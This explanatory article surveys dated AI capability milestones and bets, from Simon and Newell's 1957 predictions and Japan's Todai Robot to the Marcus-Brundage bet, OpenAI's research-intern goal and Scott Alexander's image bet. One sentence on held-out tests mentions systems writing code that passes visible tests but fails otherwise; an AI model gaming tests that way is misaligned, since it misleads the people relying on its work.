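# Dated capability milestones for AI comprehension and creativity

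## What is a dated capability milestone?

A capability milestone is a stated task that an AI system either can or cannot do, which people use to mark progress. It is dated when it has a deadline. An example is "By the end of 2027, an AI system will read a newly published novel and answer questions about it as well as a good human reader." Researchers have set such targets since the 1950s, often when arguing over whether machines can understand or create. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage currently have a bet on ten tasks, with a deadline at the end of 2027.

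The same novel could be used for a benchmark, a forecast or a bet. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. For example, one system might score 71% and another 78% on 2,000 questions about fifty novels. A benchmark has no deadline, and no score on it counts as success until someone picks one. A forecast states how likely something is, such as "there is a 60% chance that a system will manage the novel by 2027". Two forecasters can agree on the wording of a milestone and still give it probabilities of 20% and 90%, and someone can set the novel as a target for 2027 while thinking that every system will fail. A bet, unlike a milestone, needs two people who disagree, a stake, and written rules for settling it, called resolution criteria.

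### The parts of a milestone

A complete milestone specifies a task, a level of performance, the conditions, a deadline and a judge. Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence had some form of each. In his imitation game, an interrogator questions a hidden human and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing predicted that in 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the computer after five minutes of questioning. Scholars still disagree about whether he meant those numbers as a pass mark. Marcus, interviewed on WKNO FM (2014), thought Turing was only guessing how far the field would have advanced by 2000, and that other people turned the guess into a definition of intelligence.

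For the novel, the conditions are the hardest part to specify. Today the system would almost certainly be a language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions and write. The model would run with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model whose scaffold lets it search the web for reviews of the novel takes a different test from one that has only the book. Loosely specified conditions make results hard to compare even on a well-defined exam. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions on South Korea's university entrance exam, while the free version of ChatGPT got 32 of the 46 mathematics questions right. Timings, settings and tool use differed between the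 systems, so this was not a controlled comparison of the models.

The novel has to be new to avoid contamination, which is the presence of test material, or discussion of it, in a model's training data. A model trained on many student essays about *Middlemarch* can discuss Dorothea's marriage without following the plot. Held-out tests, which the system cannot access while it is working, address a related problem by checking that its solution is general. They matter most in programming, where a system can write code that passes the visible tests but fails on everything else.

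The remaining element is the judge, which can be a person or a model judge, a language model that grades another system's output. Questions about a novel have open-ended answers, so judges often use a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must contain. Model judges are fast and cheap, but their mistakes affect the result.

People set dated milestones because a vague claim cannot be shown wrong. If someone says that AI will understand stories, a believer can cite any decent plot summary as evidence and a sceptic can cite any blunder. Specifying both a task and a date prevents this, but a date alone does not. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists Mark Zuckerberg's 2016 goal of getting better than human level at vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years. The site marks the goal as missed but notes that AI systems match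 or exceed people on narrow benchmarks. Another reader could fairly call it half met, since Zuckerberg named no test of general cognition.

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

The classic early milestones came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) printed a banquet address Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. It contained four predictions for the next ten years: a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

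Simon had some evidence for his predictions, but not much. In the extracts that Conversable Economist (2020) reprints, he cited a program he had built with Newell and J. C. Shaw that found proofs of theorems, and several machines that could play rudimentary chess. He also cited the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, which composed music that "a competent judge" had found aesthetically interesting. He warned his audience that successful programs of this sort were "still very few".

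By the end of 1967, none of Simon and Newell's four predictions had clearly come true. The chess prediction was met thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, pointed out that even then no major chess organisation had recognised the match as one for the world title. His closest match for the theorem prediction was a 1996 result from Argonne National Laboratory, where automated reasoning software solved the Robbins problem, an algebra question that mathematicians had failed to solve for some sixty years. But Herbert Robbins had posed the question in the 1930s, so the program proved the theorem without discovering it. If the prediction is held to require both discovery and proof, the date would be later still.

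Sullivan had no candidate for the music prediction. It is hard to judge because Simon and Newell never said which critics had to accept the music, or how many. On the loosest reading, the ILLIAC and its one competent judge had nearly met the target before Simon spoke. The psychology prediction differs from the others because it concerns what psychologists do rather than what a machine can do. Simon regarded programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories themselves, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein call a bold claim for almost anyone but him. Computer models of the mind became influential, but "most theories" was a very high bar, and nobody had proposed a way to count them.

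The speech drew heavy criticism. In a *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, the mathematician Richard Bellman offered the mock advice "Never make negative predictions." Forty years later, in an email exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists the chess prediction as falsified. For chess, at least, both verdicts are fair, since Simon was presumably judging whether the task was achieved and the archive judges whether it was achieved by the predicted date.

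### The Todai Robot project

Japan's National Institute of Informatics avoided the problem of having no judge by using existing exams. In 2011 it began the Todai Robot project, named after the usual short form for the University of Tokyo. *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (Tainaka, 2013) gives the project's targets: a high score by 2016 on the National Center Test, the multiple-choice exam for university applicants, and a pass in 2021 on the University of Tokyo's own entrance exam. An exam already has a pass mark, a marking scheme and thousands of human candidates for comparison. Fujitsu, a partner in the project, described it as an objective benchmark for assessing where AI could replace people.

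Yusuke Miyao, one of the project's directors, told Tainaka that the exam was at a useful level of difficulty. Beating a professional at shogi, or Japanese chess, is far harder for a person than getting into the University of Tokyo, but easier for a computer, because the rules of shogi are clearer. Primary-school questions would be harder for the machine than the university's because they rely on common sense. He gave the example of a factory that builds 3 cars a day and needs to build 12. The computer of 2013 could not set up the sum because it had no concept of a factory or a car. Miyao's colleague Tetsunari Inamura added that even a pass would be only a first step towards true intelligence. The project's leader, Noriko Arai, explained in *The Limits of AI* that the goal had been to find out what AI could not do.

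Reading limited the system's scores. On a 2015 mock exam, according to slides from Japan's Cabinet Office, it scored 75 and 77 out of 100 on two mathematics papers where the national averages were below 46. In Japanese it scored 90 out of 200, against an average of 105.4. On the next year's mock exam it scored 525 points in total, against an average of 454.8, the National Institute of Informatics (2016) announced. That gave it a strong chance of admission to hundreds of private universities, but was far too low for the University of Tokyo. Mathematics was not the obstacle, since a separate release from the National Institute of Informatics (2016) reported that the system had fully solved four of the six problems on a Tokyo-style science paper.

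In November 2016 the team gave up the goal. Arai told reporters that AI was bad at questions that required "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum" (The Japan Times, 2016). The system's scores should also be discounted somewhat, because its researchers sometimes modified or annotated the questions beforehand, according to *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), a report on a rival exam-taking system. Arai said the system wrote its essays by searching textbooks and Wikipedia, picking out sentences, arranging them and polishing the result. These essays were better than most students', so a system can evidently do well on part of an exam without the ability the exam is meant to test.

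Narrower work continued, and a system from the telecoms company NTT scored 185 points on the 2019 English paper, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*. A general-purpose language model finally passed the Tokyo exam. The Tokyo company LifePrompt has been giving the exam to successive versions of ChatGPT, with cram-school teachers grading the written answers. GPT-4 failed in 2024. According to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities' entrance exams with highest scores* (2026), ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 in the 2026 science exam, where the best successful applicant scored 453, and 452 in the humanities exam, where the best scored 434.

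Reports conflict about whether AI passed in 2025. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's o1 model cleared the pass mark that year, but a company official quoted in Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) said that ChatGPT had not come close to passing in 2025. Either way, AI met the project's target roughly four years late.

In one of the 2026 tests, the cram-school company Nagase guarded against contamination by giving three models the University of Tokyo's second-stage exam on the exam days, as soon as it had finished and before answers could spread online. Nagase's *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る* (2026) reports that all three scored above 80%, while the usual minimum for admission is around 60%. Claude worked out the calculation for a figure but could not draw it, and in Japanese history the models tended to summarise the source documents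 when the question called for more. News On Japan's *ChatGPT Outperforms Top Applicants of Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* reports that ChatGPT scored 15 out of 60 in world history in the LifePrompt test.

Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* reports that Japanese, the subject that stopped the project, was still ChatGPT's worst on the 2026 national exam, at 90%. The obstacle Arai named in 2016 no longer keeps a machine out of the University of Tokyo. In 2013, Inamura left open whether a machine that gets in understands what it reads.

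### Marcus's comprehension challenge

In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, fooled about a third of its judges in a Turing test, mostly by dodging their questions. Marcus responded by proposing a replacement test in a *New Yorker* blog post. His goal, as he later quoted it in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, was a program that could "watch any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video and answer questions about its content". One of his sample questions was why Walter White of *Breaking Bad* considered having his partner killed. Jokes and evasion would not help a program pass this test, because the video contains the answers to the questions.

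The 2014 version is little more than a task, because it has no deadline, pass mark or judge. "Any arbitrary" could also mean that a system fails if it cannot understand a single baffling video. *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool* (Paritosh and Marcus, 2016) fills some of these gaps. Its example is a spy thriller too recent to have study notes online, which deals with contamination. A system would have to say who leaked the secrets, why the hero flew to Moscow and how the story makes a reader feel.

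To avoid leaving the choice of questions to one examiner, they proposed a game for three people. A reader and a judge have the story, and a guesser does not. In each round, the reader or the guesser poses a question, both answer it separately, and the judge tries to pick out the reader's answer. The question and both answers then go up on a shared board, so the guesser gradually learns the story. When new questions no longer help the judge tell the two apart, the board holds roughly what a person would know from reading the story, and its contents become the test. The method produces good questions, but it does not set how many of them a machine must get right, or by when.

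So people can look at the same systems and disagree about whether the challenge has been met. In a comment thread on the blog Astral Codex Ten, someone writing as the challenge's author asked whether it had been solved and answered "of course not". Another commenter pointed to the button under YouTube videos that lets viewers ask Google's Gemini model questions, but admitted having no figures on its accuracy. A third thought that only an unpublished script would make a fair test, since a model trained on Reddit posts could repeat somebody else's explanation of Walter White. The challenge's 2014 wording cannot settle their disagreement. It had no deadline until Marcus later began to put versions of it into bets.

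## Who has set such targets, and what do they ask for?

The comprehension challenge first got a deadline in May 2022, when Marcus included it in a bet he offered Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Musk had just tweeted that he would "be surprised if we don't have AGI" by 2029 (The Next Web, *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet*, 2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range and flexibility of a human mind. Marcus has since written a second list of tasks and agreed on a third with Brundage, and AI companies and their leaders have announced their own dates.

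### Marcus's lists of 2022 and 2024

In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus bet $100,000 against Musk's date. He thought "AGI" too vague a term to bet on, so he proposed five tasks, adapted from a recent piece he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Two tested comprehension: following a film and answering questions about a novel. The others were cooking competently in any kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can verify. Marcus predicted that AI would still be unable to do these things in 2029. Musk would win if it could do at least three, since one or two successes would not show that a system was general.

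In June 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system had to do all three. This makes the target much harder, because under the original wording Musk could have won with a film-watching program, a coding program and a proof translator from three different companies.

Marcus also argued in the letter that the AI of the time handled common situations well, because it had so much data about them, but struggled with rare ones. His example was a Tesla that had recently crashed into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport while driving itself to its owner. This is presumably why his tasks required an AI to handle any kitchen and any proof, and to write correct code reliably. A system that does well on typical cases could still fail all five tasks.

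The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake within hours, and other backers soon raised the pool to $500,000, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). Some people far more hopeful about AGI than Marcus also liked the terms, which makes his test more credible. Ben Goertzel, a long-standing AGI researcher, said that passing the tests would be real progress, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, accepted Marcus's definition of AGI. Musk had not replied a week later.

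In April 2024 Musk went further, predicting that AI would probably be "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025. Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that Musk was offered a $1 million bet, which the investor Damion Hankejh raised to $10 million. Musk did not take that bet either.

A few days later Marcus published a list of fourteen things he doubted AI could do by the end of 2025. Eleven were things he said ordinary people do. Seven of those were physical, including driving off-road, cleaning unfamiliar houses and babysitting. The other four were learning a new video game, following a film, writing biographies and obituaries, and writing legal briefs. The last three on the list were feats of the most skilled people: producing books, screenplays and discoveries worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar and a Nobel Prize, respectively.

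Marcus needed no pass mark for this list, because he took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do, and a single counterexample would refute that. He conceded that AI might manage a few of the fourteen tasks in time. The prize-level tasks make sense here because Marcus was rebutting a claim that AI would surpass the very best humans. They serve a different purpose in the bet with Brundage.

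### The ten tasks of the Marcus-Brundage bet

Brundage, who expected rapid progress, had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there. On 30 December 2024, he and Marcus published their terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* They drew the tasks from Marcus's two lists but left out everything physical, because they did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. That left four tasks from the first list and seven from the second. The film task is on both, so there are ten in total.

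Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks might be expected of ordinary adults, two require expert ability, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do.

| Level | Task | Earlier list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Watch a new mainstream film without reading reviews. Follow the twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and how they change | 2022 and 2024 |
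| Ordinary adult | Read new mainstream novels on the same terms and reliably answer questions about them, including what the text only implies | 2022 |
| Ordinary adult | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the standard of New York Times obituaries, without obvious fabrications | 2024 |
| Ordinary adult | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world | 2024 |
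| Expert | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases | 2024 |
| Expert | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert, without just joining up existing libraries | 2022 |
| Human limit | Write Pulitzer-level books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | 2024 |
| Human limit | Write Oscar-level screenplays, with little or no human involvement | 2024 |
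| Human limit | Make Nobel-level discoveries that change a field, with little or no human involvement | 2024 |
| Human limit | Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a proof checker can verify | 2022 |

The tasks changed when they were adapted for the bet. The film task combines the questions about character from 2022 with the jokes, twists and spoilers from 2024, which gives a system more ways to fail. The three prize-level tasks gained the condition about human involvement, which rules out a novelist who uses AI as an assistant. Legal briefs moved from the ordinary tasks to the expert ones. The proof task originally covered any proof in the literature, but the bettors narrowed it in an amendment.

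If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the "general" part of AGI, but they did not say what seven would show.

A panel of judges, not named in the text, will decide the bet. Both men have to agree on the judges, who have wide discretion and may consult anyone and take months to decide. In the replies to Marcus and Brundage, a reader described friends arguing over how much of a Nazi sympathiser the makers of *The Sound of Music* meant Baroness Schraeder to seem. People who had seen the film many times could not agree. One of the bettors answered that if he were a judge, he would accept "hard to say" followed by some considerations on each side.

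The judges have to decide whether a task is technically feasible, even if nobody has done it. Marcus and Brundage did not want a task to count as failed just because it had no commercial value and nobody had tried it. They suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task as a guide to a reasonable cost. Demonstrating eight tasks would then take $8 million of computing, which nobody would spend to settle a bet with $22,000 at stake. The feasibility rule helps Brundage, because he does not have to find a finished system for every task. It is easier to apply to some tasks than to others. Judges could reasonably infer from a system's record on a hundred games that it would learn the next one, but it is hard to see how they could credit a system with a Pulitzer-level book that it has not written.

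Marcus and Brundage set looser limits on specially built systems than the 2022 offer did, as Marcus later clarified it. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed, since people who write great screenplays have seen films before. Marcus and Brundage do not say how many systems would be too many, and they leave the judges to decide how general the successful ones are.

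For most of the tasks, they also did not specify how often a system has to succeed. One reader objected that a single legal brief without an invented case could be a fluke, and that the bet seemed open to cherry-picking. This is a good objection, but it does not apply to the novel and coding tasks, which explicitly require reliable performance, or to the amended proof task, which requires success on 20 test papers out of 20. For most of the others, the judges will have to decide whether one good result is enough or whether a system must succeed consistently.

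### What the odds imply

Brundage is risking $20,000 to win $2,000. If *p* is the probability that he wins, the bet breaks even for him when

2,000 × *p* = 20,000 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 10/11, or about 91%. Below that, he loses money on average. Marcus comes out ahead on average if his own chance of winning is better than one in eleven.

Neither man can profit, because both have pledged to donate their stakes. The full $22,000 will go to charity whoever wins, and the winner will choose the charity. The break-even point is still 20,000/22,000, or 10/11, because Brundage gives up guaranteed control of his own $20,000 for a chance to control all $22,000.

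The odds are very weak evidence of what Marcus believes, because someone who gave him a 15% chance of winning would gladly take his side on these terms, as would someone who gave him a 99% chance. Marcus and Brundage added a note saying that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Marcus's forecast in *2025 in AI predictions*, an online round-up, is better evidence. He said that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025.

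Other forecasters thought Brundage had made a poor bet. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the public forecasting site Metaculus gave him a 17% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). If they were right, his expected loss was about $16,000. Yet the site's forecast that AI would do at least three of Marcus's five 2022 tasks before 2030 was 96%. The two extra years explain some of that gap, but the bet's pass mark and prize-level tasks probably explain more.

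Brundage wins if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks, and Marcus wins if it fails any three. Three of the tasks are prize-level: the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. The other seven cover films, novels, obituaries, games, briefs, code and proofs. If AI does all seven, Brundage still needs one prize-level success. He needs two if AI misses one of the seven, and all three if it misses two.

To justify the odds, Brundage had to be at least 91% sure that, within three years, AI would produce prize-level work of some kind and fail at almost none of the other tasks. If all ten tasks were equally likely and independent, each would need a probability of about 89% for him to break even. In practice they are not independent, since a better language model would help with most of them.

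Several readers saw the problem immediately, and one wrote that the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks were "verging on 'super' intelligence" and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. Hardly any human could pass them, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. Another thought the two writing tasks might be feasible if judges only had to mistake an AI's work for that of prize-winning authors. The bettors claimed only that passing eight tasks would be strong evidence of AGI, not that it was necessary for AGI. A win for Brundage would therefore be much more informative about general intelligence than a win for Marcus.

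### OpenAI's research intern

AI developers also set themselves dated targets. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced two in a livestream. The company was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

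Altman's wording was cautious. He introduced the first date with "we think it is plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a post on X, he called both dates internal goals and warned that OpenAI "may totally fail". He also wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models.

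Neither target came with a test. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that Altman said OpenAI would build the 2028 researcher and "define what that means" rather than look for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone. In March 2026, before the intern's deadline, The Decoder reported that Pachocki had in mind a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. He was already letting AI run, over a weekend, experiments that had once taken him a week of coding, but he would not yet let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

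On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its first goal, an AI research intern, "according to our measurements". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defined the intern as a system capable of "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition omits the hundreds of thousands of GPUs mentioned in the original goal and sets no pass mark, such as the share of tasks the system must complete.

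Much of the evidence concerned how heavily OpenAI's researchers were using AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI measured running time, and an agent can run for a day without producing anything useful. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown over the same period, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

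The success rates are more relevant to the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

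Those interventions do not count against the claim, since the definition allows for human direction and human interns also need help. OpenAI met the goal as it defined it, but the definition is modest, and an outsider could not have said beforehand which results would count as failure. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observed that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade.

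OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards the 2028 target. It describes the automated researcher as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning, the technique behind today's models, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. According to Kahn, the system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. In August 2026, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output of OpenAI's agents, and people chose the company's research priorities. The 2028 target therefore depends largely on work that researchers have hardly begun to hand over to agents.

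### Forecasts by Musk and Amodei

On 31 August 2026 Musk posted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". Marcus (2026) quoted the post in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* and wrote that Musk had again ignored an offer to bet $1 million. In Marcus's view, Musk had quietly moved the date of his failed forecast for 2025.

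Musk's deadline is the same as Brundage's, but his claim is much stronger. Brundage can win even if AI fails two of the ten tasks. Musk's "anything" allows no failures, and "superhuman" is a higher standard than the bet sets for following a film or writing an obituary. Of the ten tasks, only the Nobel-level discovery might fall outside his claim, if it required laboratory work. In principle, one digital task that people still do better would refute his forecast, but his supporters could argue about whether the task is wholly digital, or what counts as superhuman at writing novels. *2025 in AI predictions* rated Musk's earlier forecast "mostly false", with the caveat that AI's uneven abilities made that one hard to evaluate too.

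Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a narrower forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Observer reported that he thought the industry was six to 12 months from AI handling most software engineering end to end, which would be between July 2026 and January 2027.

Whether Amodei was right depends on how one reads "most" and "end to end". In the same month Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But software engineers also work out what a customer needs, choose a design, test the result and repair it when it breaks. AI could write every line while people still did much of this other work. Marcus's coding task is easier to grade because it specifies a number of lines and a standard of correctness, though it covers a much smaller part of an engineer's job.

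### Who checks the result

When a company sets a goal, it usually also judges whether the goal has been met. It has the best information, since no outsider can see how often OpenAI's agents succeed at its researchers' tasks, but it also has the most to gain from a pass. Unlike a forecaster, it can affect the result by putting more people and computing into the project or by choosing a definition that suits what it has built. Publishing the measurements helps, because outsiders can at least argue about whether they support the claim.

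Nobody in particular is responsible for checking predictions. In *Promises are cheap* (February 2026), Marcus argued that technology executives had learned they could make bold predictions without consequences. He wanted newspapers to report a forecaster's record and financial interests alongside each new claim. One of his examples was a scientist, Geoffrey Hinton, who said about a decade ago that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The number of radiologists has kept growing, which shows that Hinton's advice was bad but does not settle how well AI reads scans.

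Volunteers do some of this checking by collecting old forecasts and scoring them. Their work is easier when the forecaster has given probabilities, as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra did in ten forecasts for the end of 2026. A person who gives 80% to each of five events should expect about four of them to happen. Musk's "will be able to" is much harder to score because it doesn't include a probability.

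Both sides of a bet accept the judges beforehand, and each has a reason to object if the other stretches the wording. The result is therefore harder to distort than a company's verdict on its own goal, though judges with wide discretion could still reasonably decide a close case either way. A bet also requires someone to take the other side. Musk never answered Marcus, so Musk's forecasts for 2025, 2027 and 2029 have no agreed judges. Brundage did answer, and his bet with Marcus is the only one of these targets whose wording both an optimist and a sceptic have accepted.

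## How is a loosely worded target turned into something judges can grade?

Operationalisation means turning a loosely worded ability into a task, conditions and a pass mark that someone can check. Without it, two people can accept the same words and still have different tests in mind. In 2022, for example, Marcus asked whether AI could read a novel and "reliably answer questions" about its plot, characters, conflicts and motivations, but nearly every part of that question left something unspecified.

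### The novel task

In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander took Marcus's target to mean reading a novel that nobody had ever discussed. On the easiest reading, AI had already met the target in 2022, since Google's LaMDA chatbot could talk about the themes of *Les Misérables*, which people have been discussing for over 150 years. *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, a market on the forecast-trading site Manifold, sets a slightly looser rule for the same task. Its author promises to choose a book that came out after the model's training and to put the whole text in the prompt. The two rules differ mainly for a model that can search the web, since only Alexander's excludes a new book that already has reviews.

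The target also depends on which human readers the system has to match. One commenter on the market expected that by 2029 AI would answer questions about *Macbeth* as well as an average middle-school pupil, but doubted that it would pass the exams of a rigorous undergraduate literature programme. The same system could meet the first standard and fail the second. The Marcus-Brundage bet sets the lower standard, since it requires inferences clear to "ordinary people".

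"Reliably" is just as open to interpretation. Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge asks it 50. If the pass mark is 80%, the system will almost always pass. If it has to get all 50 right, it will pass about one time in 200, and most human readers would fail too.

The help a system gets and the money it can spend can also change the result. The market's author supplies the full text and asks short questions rather than setting essays, so the system never has to build a long argument. The Marcus-Brundage bet's budget of about $1 million per task would let a system read the book thousands of times and compare its answers. By contrast, Manifold's *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able* (2024), a market on writing a short program, counts only models that its author can use for less than $50. When this market opened, that limit ruled out o1-pro and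 o3, two of OpenAI's strongest models.

Traders gave the novel task a 96% chance of success. But the market's author will both set the test and judge the result, so the traders were predicting one person's verdict. Marcus could set a harder test and reach the opposite verdict on the same system.

### Scott Alexander's image bet

In June 2022 Alexander had a similar argument about pictures, which led to a much more precise test. OpenAI's new image generator, DALL·E 2, could draw most of the things in a description but often combined them wrongly. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. It lacked compositionality, the ability to combine parts into the right whole. Alexander expected better models to fix the problem within months. A commenter called Vitor thought a fix required a real internal model of the world and seemed "AI-complete",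 meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

They bet $100 on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, they would give the best image model available five prompts, each for a scene in a particular style:

- stained glass: a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- oil painting: a factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
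- digital art: a desert, which a child is crossing on a llama with a bell on its tail
- 3D render: outer space, where an astronaut holds a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art: a cathedral, where a farmer holds a red basketball

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was right "in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

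Three months later, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as an attempt at a farmer. Another Google model, Parti, passed only two prompts within ten images each, but passed a third on the eleventh image.

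Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, had ten of his evaluators grade Imagen's pictures. Only the cat prompt clearly passed. The evaluators split five to five on the best llama picture, partly because some of them took the bell for a globe. None of them saw a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Surge AI also showed people some of the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody put the bell on the llama's tail or mentioned a cathedral. This test is stricter than Alexander's and arguably fairer, because someone who knows there should be a bell will look for something that could be one.

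Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet continued. In the retraction, which the archive page *Edwin Chen* reproduces, he apologised to Vitor and wrote that most people thought one or two of the prompts had succeeded, not three.

| Date | Model | Who graded it | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
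| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 of 5 |

Chen (2024) reported the January 2024 results image by image in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. DALL·E 3 got the cat right in nine images out of ten and the farmer in two, but both prompts counted as passes. If the rule had required most of the images to be right, DALL·E 3 would have passed one prompt out of five.

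The one-in-ten rule is more forgiving than it sounds. If a model has a probability *p* of getting a given prompt right in each image, and the images are independent, it passes that prompt with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>

At *p* = 20%, this is 89%. A model that failed four times out of five on every prompt would still win the whole bet about 99% of the time.

Forecasters had expected an earlier win. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), they put the chance of a win during 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction" at 90%. They may have misjudged Chen as well as the models. Two of DALL·E 3's astronaut pictures came close, but Chen failed one because the fox seemed to be floating beside the astronaut and the other because its lipstick did not look like lipstick. If he had been more lenient, the score would have been three.

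By December 2024, Imagen 3 had probably met the terms of the bet. Alexander gave it three out of five, and *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a reader's post on the forum LessWrong, gave it four using only four images per prompt. Alexander could not reach Chen to confirm the result, so he waited for the deadline. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o got all five prompts right on its first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint.

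In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but not that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them, deliberately or not. He gave GPT-4o a new prompt asking for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row.

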